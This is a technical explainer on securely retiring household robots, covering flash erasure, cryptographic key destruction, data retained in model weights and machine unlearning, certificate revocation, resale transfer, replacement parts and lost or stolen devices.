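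The draft doesn't treat soldered memory separately. Its definitions have the following consequences for a robot whose memory chip is soldered to the main board.

| Level | What it protects against | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the device's normal interface | A factory reset |
| Purge | The best laboratory methods, while leaving the memory potentially usable | A reset that runs Sanitize or destroys the encryption key |
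| Destroy | The best laboratory methods, with the memory unusable afterwards | Physical destruction of the chip, and in practice the board |

A factory reset that only deletes the pointers to files still counts as clearing if the user's interface offers no way to recover the files. Echo Dots may therefore have met this standard while their passwords were still in memory. Clearing might be enough when a robot moves between rooms in the same office, but it is too weak for a robot that has recorded a home and is going to a stranger.

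Owners can often remove a laptop's drive and purge it with a separate tool, but they can purge a robot's soldered memory only if the maker has built purging into the reset. A sanitize operation can take a long time, and unplugging the robot interrupts it. The robot should therefore resume the operation when power returns, and not start normally until the operation has finished.

Some familiar methods of destruction don't work on flash. A strong magnet can wipe some older hard disks, but the draft warns against relying on one for flash. Bending a chip or making a hole in it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverising anything but the least sensitive media, because modern chips pack so much data into a small space. It lists melting and incineration as alternatives. These are jobs for a specialist company because burning circuit boards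 give off toxic fumes.

### Cryptographic erase on the household robot

Cryptographic erase sanitises encrypted data by destroying the only key to it. The robot doesn't have to find every old copy of a recording, because none of them can be read without the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that erasure typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the memory.

When the household robot first starts, it chooses a random 256-bit disk key, D, and uses it to encrypt everything it writes to the data partition. It needs D again after every restart, but storing D in readable form would defeat the purpose. The trusted execution environment therefore derives a second key, K, from a secret in the chip's fuses, much as the isolated program on a Jetson derives its passphrase. It then encrypts D with K, which engineers call wrapping:

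W = E<sub>K</sub>(D)

The robot stores only W, the wrapped key. Each time it starts, it derives K, uses K to recover D from W, and unlocks the partition. To erase the partition, the robot destroys W. The encrypted recordings remain in the memory, but reading them would require guessing D from among 2<sup>256</sup> possible values.

The reset doesn't destroy K, because nobody can clear the fuses it comes from. The chip can derive K again at any time, so the erasure succeeds only if every copy of W is gone. But W is usually a small item in flash memory, and the controller moves it around like any other data.

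| Event | Block 12 | Block 87 | Can the chip still recover D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start | W | Empty | Yes |
| Wear levelling moves W | Old copy of W | W | Yes |
| Factory reset deletes W | Old copy of W | Deleted copy of W | Yes, if someone recovers either copy |
| Controller erases both blocks | Empty | Empty | No |

After the third event, the robot's software reports that W no longer exists, and an ordinary inspection would confirm this. But someone who can read the memory directly and get the same chip to unwrap an old copy can still recover the data.

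The simplest remedy is to run Sanitize after deleting W. The maker can also keep W in a small separate memory that the chip erases directly. A third method makes old copies of W useless by changing K at every reset. The hardware could calculate

K = H(S ‖ n)

where H is a hash function, S is the secret in the fuses, and n is the number of resets, counted in fuses like the security versions in rollback protection. The count can't go down, so the chip can't derive the previous K again. Sixteen fuses would allow 16 resets. But the chip designer has to plan for this before manufacture, and an attacker who managed to extract S could still calculate every earlier K.

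Encrypting the disk directly with a fixed key in the fuses would be worse, because the robot could not destroy that key. Giese and Noubir point out that anyone who later extracted it could decrypt old data.

### Other ways a cryptographic erase can fail

Encryption has to start before the robot stores any sensitive data. If the robot records for a week and then turns encryption on, unencrypted copies of those recordings may remain in old blocks. The draft says not to rely on cryptographic erase in that case. The same problem can affect the maker's weights. If the factory installs them unencrypted, as Jetson's standard set-up does with the main partition, readable copies may remain after the robot encrypts them.

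The key must also be hard to guess. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2<sup>32</sup> different disk keys, a computer that tried a million a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. No other copy of the key can remain, either. A maker that keeps a recovery key in the cloud has to destroy it too, along with any copy of D that the robot wrapped with an earlier K.

Encryption gives limited protection if nobody resets the robot. It would have protected the passwords in the broken Echo Dots from someone who read only the flash. But a robot that unlocks its own disk will also do so for someone who repairs its power supply, and a software flaw may then expose the data. Giese and Noubir extracted the keys from a Xiaomi smart speaker with encrypted storage after installing an older version of its firmware that had a known kind of weakness. Rollback protection should have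 prevented this.

A maker can encrypt the household's data with one key and its own model weights with another. An owner who sells the robot destroys only the first key, while a recycler who scraps it destroys both. This works only if the software never writes household data outside the partition the first key protects. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole device whenever possible, because data often ends up in unexpected places, such as logs.

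### What the weights reveal

A robot that has learned in its owner's home may keep information about the household in its weights even after it deletes every recording. In the earlier two-weight model, for example, correcting the speed in the patched scene changed the weights by −0.3 and −0.9, which are in the same proportion as the camera numbers for that scene, 1 and 3.

Anyone with both versions of this model can subtract one from the other and recover the scene, apart from its overall scale. If every robot leaves the factory with the same model, other owners also have the original version. Deleting the camera image doesn't prevent this recovery, because the change in the weights preserves the image's contents.

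Real models are much harder to read this way. Training on thousands of images mixes thousands of changes together, and the non-linear layers complicate the relationship between an image and the changes it causes. The risk of someone recovering training data is greatest when the robot has learned from only a few examples, trained on them many times, or learned something unusual, such as a rare name. An attacker can also recover more from the weights than from the robot's answers alone.

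A model can reveal who lived in a house even if no picture can be recovered from it. If it was built to recognise the owner's face, someone can give it photographs and see which one it recognises. Membership inference attacks similarly test whether an example was in the training data, often by measuring the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on.

### Deleting, restoring or unlearning

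An owner has three ways to remove what a model has learned.

| Method | What it removes | What the robot can do afterwards | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | Everything in the weights | Nothing that needs the model | Scrapping |
| Restore the factory model | Everything learned since manufacture | What it could do when new | Resale or return |
| Machine unlearning | The influence of chosen data, as far as tests can show | Most of what it has learned | An owner who keeps the robot |

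The first two work only if the robot also sanitises the adapted weights. Loading the factory model writes it to new flash blocks, so the old version can survive just as an old password can. The robot also has to erase its conversation memory, learned skills and every restore point, since any of these might bring back what it learned.

A manufacturer can make this easier by leaving the factory weights unchanged and storing what the robot learns in a separate file. If the household's disk key encrypts that file, one cryptographic erase removes both what the robot learned and the recordings. The clean factory model stays on the robot, so it doesn't have to be downloaded again, which matters if the manufacturer's server has closed.

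Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Someone might want a robot to forget a former partner's face, for example, but remember the children's. *FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that does this on the device, so the data doesn't have to go to a server. Its method builds on Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which estimates how important each weight is for the data to be forgotten and for the training data as a whole.

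For one of the tested models, the method changes a weight only if its importance for the unwanted data is more than ten times its overall importance. It then multiplies the weight by the ratio of its overall importance to its importance for the unwanted data. Suppose a weight of 0.8 has an overall importance of 0.02. If its importance for the unwanted data is 0.5, the method multiplies it by 0.04, leaving 0.032. If its importance for the unwanted data is 0.1, the weight stays at 0.8.

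FiCABU starts with the layers nearest the output, which tend to contain the most specific details, and stops when the model does no better than random guessing on the unwanted data. It also makes smaller changes to the earlier layers. Cho and colleagues tested a prototype on a classifier of everyday objects and on a face recogniser.

| Accuracy | Before | SSD | FiCABU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to remember | 96.96% | 88.87% | 93.08% |
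| Objects to forget | 96.40% | 0.41% | 1.21% |
| Faces to remember | 98.11% | 97.95% | 98.02% |
| Faces to forget | 97.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

FiCABU used 6.48% as much energy as SSD for the objects and 0.13% as much for the faces, which makes unlearning on a battery-powered device plausible. In simulations that used only its early stopping, the average score of a membership inference attack fell from 79.56% to 5.44% for one object classifier and from 41.61% to 0.11% for the face recogniser. It fell less for a second object classifier, from 49.33% to 17.42%.

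These results don't show that the information was removed from the weights. For the faces, FiCABU needed about 0.001% of SSD's computation, which suggests that it changed little more than the last layer before stopping. The earlier layers may still distinguish the forgotten person's face, and someone with the weights might restore recognition by retraining the last layer. Cho and colleagues also didn't compare the result with a model retrained without the unwanted data.

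The tests covered small image classifiers and removed whole categories, such as one person's face. Forgetting a single conversation or one afternoon in the kitchen is a different task, and the tests don't show that the method works on a robot's movement model. The robot would also need a batch of the data it is supposed to forget (Cho and colleagues used 64 images), so an owner who had already deleted the recordings couldn't use the method. In addition, the robot would have to store an importance value for every weight. Even at one byte per value, this would take another 8 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

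Unlearning has no advantage over restoring the factory model when a robot is leaving the household. It is more useful to an owner who keeps the robot and would otherwise lose years of its learning.

### Checking that the data is gone

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verifying that the erasure procedure finished without errors from validating that it made the data unrecoverable. A reset that deletes only the pointers to the data and reports success passes verification, but an inspector who knows how flash memory works should fail it at validation.

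Even a report of success should be read carefully. The draft includes a sample statement from an imaginary drive maker. Its drive tries to rewrite any defective spot where it had stored a key, then reports success if the rest of the operation works. A buyer who reads such a statement should ask what happens when the rewrite fails.

Reading the memory through the normal interface isn't a good test of erasure, because old blocks don't appear there. Cryptographic erase is harder still to inspect, since the encrypted data is supposed to remain. The maker or an independent laboratory can instead run an experiment like Giese and Noubir's, putting recognisable data on some robots, resetting them and reading their memory chips directly. They should look for old copies of the wrapped key as well as for the data. If one reset in ten leaves a trace, testing 30 robots gives a 96% chance of finding at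 least one.

Ahn and Lee propose a check inside the memory chip itself. After a deletion, the chip compares the block with the original data and counts the bits that differ. Changing a few bits doesn't make the data unrecoverable, because flash chips routinely correct errors. If the chip can correct 40 wrong bits and the deletion has changed only 30, the data can still be recovered. The check requires keeping the original data until the comparison is over, and then erasing that copy too.

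Restoring a robot's factory model is easier to verify than unlearning. After the restore, the robot can hash the weights and compare the result with the maker's published hash. A match shows that the active model contains nothing from the household, although old copies may remain elsewhere in memory. Unlearning produces new weights, so there is no published hash to compare them with. Testers can only attack the model to see whether they can recover household data, and if they fail, a better attack may still succeed later.

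A company that retires many robots should keep an erasure certificate for each memory device, listing its serial number, the method and tool used, and who checked the result. A household needs something simpler, such as a report signed by the robot's chip. If the robot has a reset counter in the fuses, the report could contain the new count, the hash of the restored model and a random number from the owner's phone. The higher count would be evidence that the chip can no longer derive the old key, even if copies of the wrapped key remain in the flash. The owner would still have to trust that the maker built the counter as described, but an outside laboratory can test this on a few robots before the maker sells the rest.

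## Cutting off retired devices, and handling resale, parts and loss

Erasing a robot leaves other computers' records of it unchanged. The maker's cloud service still lists its certificate, owner and permissions. The home router still accepts its Wi-Fi password, the owner's phone may hold a key for commanding it, and other robots may act on its messages. Anyone who copied the robot's secret key before it was erased can still use that key after the robot has gone to a recycler.

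These records can also disagree. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of Tuya's smart-home app in which an owner gave a guest access to a device and later removed the guest completely. The cloud service then refused the guest's commands, but the device still accepted them over the local network. A former tenant who could still join the Wi-Fi would keep control of the device. Restarting the router probably wouldn't help. In *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025), earlier logins to every device tested stayed valid after router restarts, Wi-Fi reconnections and changes of network address.

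An office or hospital may keep its own record of each device. Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built a network in which a login server checks each device's certificate when it joins. When the system detected suspicious traffic, it disconnected the device in 336 milliseconds on average and took another 112 milliseconds to revoke its certificate (declare it invalid before its expiry date). A network needs both steps, because a disconnected device with a valid certificate can log back in, and revocation alone may leave an existing connection open. Robots that communicate directly have the same problem. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that a compromised program in ROS 2 can keep its access after its certificate has been revoked.

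### Product lines, single robots and parts

The consultancy Exponent (2026) distinguishes between retiring a product line, a single unit and a single part. It argues that companies and regulators plan mainly for the end of a product line, although single units and parts leave service far more often. If a maker sells 10,000 robots and each gets three replacement parts, it will retire one product line, 10,000 robots and 30,000 parts.

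| What leaves service | Access to withdraw | Records to keep or change |
|---|---|---|
| Product line | Cloud service, update channel and remaining certificates, after a final update and warning | Support dates, final software, number of robots still in use |
| One robot | Its certificate, tokens, permissions and network passwords | Inventory entry; logs needed for an accident inquiry or warranty claim |
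| One part | Its keys and its pairing with the robot | The robot's list of parts and software; cause of the failure |

Revoking access at the wrong level can disable working machines. Microsoft warns users of its Azure device service that revoking an issuing authority affects every device whose certificate it issued, and that those devices need new certificates before they can log in normally. Revoking the authority is reasonable if someone has stolen its key, but not if an owner is scrapping a single robot.

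### Retiring the household robot in order

1. The robot puts down whatever it is holding, returns to its dock and locks its brakes. Someone then disables the motors.
2. The owner or maker copies any records needed for an accident inquiry or a warranty claim, encrypts them and sets a date for deleting them.
3. The maker revokes the robot's certificate and cancels its tokens. The owner removes its access to the Wi-Fi and to other devices.
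4. The cloud service closes any open connection and stops accepting commands for the robot, and the update service stops sending it software.
5. The robot erases its data, keys and learned models, then signs a report. If it is going for scrap, it destroys its identity key last.
6. The maker checks the report and tries the old credentials to confirm that every service refuses them.
7. The maker removes the robot from its active inventory but keeps the serial number on a list of retired robots, so that nobody can register it again.

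A device's records have to be saved before it is erased because they may be the only evidence of what happened. *Telematics*, from Britain's College of Policing, describes a car as a "digital witness" that may have recorded its speed, its stops and when a door opened. A household robot's logs could similarly show whether a faulty motor or a stranger's command caused a person's injury.

The robot can still report its erasure after step 4. Its owner's phone can collect the report over Bluetooth and send it to the maker. The maker can verify the signature because revoking a certificate doesn't change the public key inside it, but should accept that key only for this report.

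If the owner erases the robot first, the withdrawal may never happen. *Discovering and Understanding the Security Hazards in the Interactions between IoT Devices* (2018) describes how resetting a smart-home device while it is offline removes the link to its owner from the device but not from the cloud service. Erasing the robot may also delete the credentials it needs to request removal from the service. An interruption does less harm if withdrawal comes first. The robot then still contains private data, but it can't connect to anything, and the owner still has it and can finish erasing it.

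### Certificates that outlast the robot

Suppose a robot has a certificate valid for ten years and its owner scraps it after three. If other devices check only the signature and expiry date, a copy of its key will work for seven more years. They also need to check for revocation, but many home devices don't do even the basic checks properly. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) tested connections from 40 devices by substituting false server certificates, and concluded that many consumer devices are vulnerable to this. Such devices are unlikely to detect a revoked certificate either.

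Revocation lists can also be too long for small devices to store. *Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (2019), which concerns smart electricity meters, mentions a chip flaw that led to more than 700,000 certificates being revoked. At 20 bytes each, their serial numbers would take up 14 megabytes. *Atlas* (2026) proposes compressing the list into a filter that gateways and servers check, so the devices don't have to store it.

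A Bloom filter, one common kind, is a row of bits that all start at 0. The maker runs each revoked certificate through several hash functions, which each give a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a certificate, a gateway looks up its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate isn't on the list, and if all are 1, it probably is. With ten bits per certificate and seven hash functions, the 700,000 entries fit into 875 kilobytes, but about 0.8% of valid certificates look revoked. That would be about 80 robots in a fleet of 10,000, so the gateway should check the full list before refusing a robot.

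The maker can also issue certificates that expire quickly and refuse to renew them for retired robots. The figures below assume that each of 10,000 robots renews its certificate after two thirds of the certificate's lifetime.

| Certificate lasts | Longest a copied key can work after retirement | Shortest absence that can lock out a working robot | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 3.3 years | 1,500 |
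| 90 days | 90 days | 30 days | 61,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 10 days | 183,000 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 1 day | 1.8 million |

Short-lived certificates limit the damage even if nobody checks for revocation, but a failure of the renewal server could stop robots that are still in use. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on machine identities, warns that expired certificates can disable control channels or cause outages across a fleet. A good compromise is to give the robot a 90-day certificate for everyday use and use its permanent factory identity only to request new ones. Then only the maker's renewal server has to accept the permanent identity, and that server can easily check the list of retired robots.

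### Selling the robot

Deleting an account may not end the seller's access to a device. Security Affairs reports that login tokens for Ecovacs home robots stayed on the company's servers after users deleted their accounts, which could let a previous owner spy on someone who bought the robot second-hand. So the maker has to cancel every token and phone key linked to the robot, including those of guests and technicians.

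*Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2024) proposes a method in which the seller asks the maker to transfer the device and proves that they own it. The maker then transfers it only to a buyer who can supply the details agreed for that sale. *Ownership Authentication Transfer Protocol for Ubiquitous Computing Devices* (2012) describes a scheme in which neither the seller nor the buyer can use the device if the transfer is incomplete. This deters thieves, but a failed connection could leave an honest buyer with a useless robot. It seems better for the seller to remain the registered owner until the buyer's claim succeeds.

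The buyer needs a new certificate, new permissions and a new set-up password. The robot keeps its factory key, but the seller shouldn't be able to use anything they learned while they owned it. *Baseline Functionality for Security and Control of Commodity IoT Devices* (Miettinen, van Oorschot and Sadeghi, 2018) proposes a way to produce the passwords. The maker picks a secret for each device, hashes it, say, 200 times, and stores the result in the device. The next owner's password is the result of the 199th hash. The device hashes this password once and compares the result with the stored value. If they match, it replaces the stored value with the password. The owner after that gets the result of the 198th hash. Earlier owners can't calculate later passwords because hashing works in only one direction.

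In this design, the maker records who asks for the next password but doesn't require proof that the current owner has agreed to the sale, so a thief could ask for it too. Miettinen and colleagues don't specify who would run the password service if the maker closed.

A maker can deter theft by keeping a robot locked to its registered owner even after a factory reset. But many honest sellers forget to release their devices, and a locked robot may end up as scrap. Letting anyone who has the robot claim it would avoid this waste but make stolen robots easy to sell. Instead, the maker could accept a claim with proof of purchase, notify the registered owner, and release the robot if the owner doesn't object within, say, two weeks. The maker should release any remaining locks when it stops supporting the robot, since nobody will be there to handle claims.

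### Parts that leave and parts that enter

A repair can expose a household's data even if the owner keeps the robot. Inter Press Service's *Hacker buys old Tesla parts on eBay* reports that a researcher obtained 13 used Tesla computers, 12 of them through eBay. They contained phone books, home addresses, unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords and session cookies that gave access to Netflix and YouTube accounts. The last location recorded on all 13 was a Tesla service centre. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla*, the company told one customer that the computers sold on eBay were stolen and that its service centres do wipe personal data. If these computers were stolen, nobody had wiped them first.

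Quarkslab, a French security company, later bought a communication unit from a BYD Seal electric car. iTnews' *Dead cars tell tales by storing data that's never wiped* reports that the unit came from a Polish salvage yard. The unit held readable Wi-Fi credentials and location logs, which recorded the car's route from its factory in China to Britain and then to Poland, where it was dismantled. Many of the logged positions in Britain were at one spot, and the researchers matched the place and date to a public Facebook post about an accident.

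A technician should erase a working part before removing it. A broken part may not be able to erase itself, so the maker has to withdraw its keys on the servers and the repair shop should destroy its memory. The designer can also split the secret that protects the disk between two circuit boards:

K = H(S<sub>1</sub> ‖ S<sub>2</sub>)

where H is a hash function, S<sub>1</sub> is a secret in the main computer's chip and S<sub>2</sub> is a secret stored on another board. Someone who buys only the old computer can't calculate K and so can't unlock the disk. This doesn't help if a thief takes the whole robot, and if either board fails the owner needs a backup of the data.

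A used part may be stolen or have altered firmware. Before relying on it, the robot should check the part's certificate against the revocation list, install current firmware on it, and agree on a new key with it. A camera also needs calibrating, because a robot that misjudges where its arm is could hurt someone. Makers can misuse such checks to block independent repairers and cheap parts. A fairer rule is to refuse parts that are reported stolen or fail a safety test, and let the owner approve any others after a warning. The maker should then add the part to the robot's inventory, or a later search for a faulty camera library will miss it.

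### Lost, stolen and captured machines

When a robot is lost or stolen, its owner can no longer stop it, copy its records or press its reset button. The maker can still revoke the robot's certificate and cancel its tokens at once, because these steps happen on the maker's own servers. A remote wipe is much less certain, because the command waits in the cloud until the robot connects, and a thief can keep it offline. Remote wiping is also dangerous if an attacker gains control of it, so the maker should limit how many robots one account can wipe.

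A lost device can hold readable data that its owner can't erase remotely. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said it wasn't encrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and examine code that showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. The drone had no antenna for contacting an operator, so its operator couldn't have wiped it remotely. Other drones of this kind failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

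Encryption would have given limited protection if the computer could still unlock its own disk. A stronger design needs a number from outside:

K = H(S ‖ r)

Here S is the chip's secret and r is a random number that the maker's service or the owner's phone sends after every restart. The robot keeps r and the keys it unlocks only in working memory, so they are lost when the power goes off. Once the owner reports the robot missing, the service stops sending r, and the owner removes the robot from the phone app. A thief who keeps the robot switched on still has an unlocked machine, so the robot should also discard these keys after a set time without contact, perhaps 14 days. A survey drone working out of radio range could receive r before take-off and discard it soon after the flight should have ended.

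Keys that expire unless renewed can also lock out the rightful owner, such as after a long holiday or if the maker's servers fail, so the owner needs a recovery code stored away from the robot. Expiry should lock the data and block new tasks, but the robot must still be able to put down what it is holding and stop safely.

Tamper-triggered erasure acts faster. When a sensor detects someone opening or drilling into the case, a small circuit with its own battery destroys the key. But a fall, a weak battery or a legitimate repair can also set off the sensor. If that happens once in every 1,000 years of robot use, a fleet of 10,000 would have ten false erasures a year. If thieves steal 20 of those robots a year and one thief in ten can read a memory chip, the sensor would protect the data of two households a year and wipe the data of ten others.

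How readily a device should erase itself depends on what its owner would lose. A drone operator who keeps a copy of everything at base loses little from a false alarm. A household could lose years of a robot's learning, so its robot should lock itself first and erase only if there is further evidence of an attack or the owner confirms it was stolen. In either case, the device should destroy only the keys to private data and valuable weights, never the software that controls brakes or balance.

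If the robot is found, the maker should reinstall the firmware, inspect the boards and issue a new certificate before the owner reconnects it to the home network, because whoever had the robot could have altered its software or added a part. If that person may have extracted the factory key, the maker also has to replace the board that holds the key.
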